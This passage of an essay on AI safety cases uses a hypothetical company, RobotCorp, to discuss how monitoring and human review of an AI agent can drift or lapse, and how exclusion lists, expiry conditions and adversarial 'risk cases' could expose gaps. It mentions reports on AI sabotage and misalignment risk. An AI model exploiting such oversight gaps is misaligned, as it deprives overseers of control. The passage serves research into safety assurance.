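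Carlucci and colleagues also describe a sudden version of the problem. A company that upgrades its model overnight may still be using monitoring tuned for the old one. RobotCorp's revalidation rule addresses this well, but it helps less when the agent's own work gradually becomes the standard by which people judge its new work, because no single change would trigger revalidation.

Barrett and colleagues partly address the problem of overworked reviewers. One of their planned trials would measure whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they review more changes. RobotCorp would have to repeat the trial during the claim window, since a good result in the first week wouldn't reveal a decline in the third month.

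Carlucci and colleagues based their systems-thinking analysis on public descriptions of how companies are supposed to work, and they haven't confirmed that any of the patterns they describe occurs in practice. They dropped one early idea because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. Their method for studying gradual drift also assumes that everyone, including the AI, is doing their best under imperfect conditions. A control argument assumes the opposite, so the method is best used alongside one.

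They don't offer a better number either, because they concluded that nobody could yet properly estimate the probability of losing control. There is no established way to divide the event into measurable steps and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are too immature. RobotCorp could still reduce these dangers, but it would have trouble assigning them a share of its 1 in 10,000.

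### Putting the omissions on paper

The easiest remedy is to attach a list of exclusions to the claim. Each entry should identify what the claim doesn't cover, who is responsible for it and whether a bound exists. RobotCorp's list might include "Harm from human malice: security team, below 1 in 20,000, argument not yet written." A customer who read that would understand that the top-level number relied partly on an argument RobotCorp had yet to write.

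A list of exclusions can become an excuse for leaving out everything difficult. Barrett and colleagues usefully suggest asking whether a case became coherent only because its author narrowed the system's boundary. They also narrowed their own decision, but explained why.

Somebody should then add the cases together and confirm that they all use the same definition of harm, the same period and the same version of the system, and that each mixed scenario appears at least once. If a case is missing, RobotCorp would have to withdraw the total and publish only the narrower bounds it can defend.

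The claim should also expire when circumstances change, even if its three months aren't over. For example, METR noted in its updated review in May that Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed separately. Events can also undermine a conclusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August.

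Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor a system continuously and revoke its approval as soon as evidence invalidates the safety case. For RobotCorp, that evidence might include an accident at another company using the same agent. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements that would reveal gradual drift, such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

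Expiry conditions are useless if nobody has the authority to act on them. Carlucci and colleagues examined what frontier developers and regulators had published and found a named role that could expand a deployment but none that could cut one back. The companies may have assigned someone to do this internally, but outsiders can't tell.

These remedies all depend on someone noticing an omission, and the people who write a safety case are badly placed to do so. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may miss the gaps. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would concentrate on how a system might fail.

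Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and add a risk case, in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The two sides would respond to each other several times and meet in person, much as experts do at the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. Regulators could pay for the risk case so that at least as much expert effort went into it as into the developer's safety case. The evaluators would consider both cases before deciding.

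AI companies already get some outside criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's sabotage report and then a revised version in March. But reviewers can overlook the same things as the developer, because they usually start from the developer's argument rather than starting from the harm and working backwards, as a risk case does.

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried something similar by writing three "counter-cases". In these, they argued that the company's tests couldn't support its claim, that the case relied too heavily on human oversight, and that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. The third was the most useful for finding omissions because it concerned evidence that the safety case left out entirely.

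A numerical claim would give critics writing a risk case a clear target. To defeat RobotCorp's claim, they would only have to show that one neglected route to harm had a probability above 1 in 10,000. But almost anyone can imagine a route to disaster and assign it a probability of 1 in 5,000. Evaluators would have to ask the critics for evidence too, though less than they asked of RobotCorp, which has the burden of proof.
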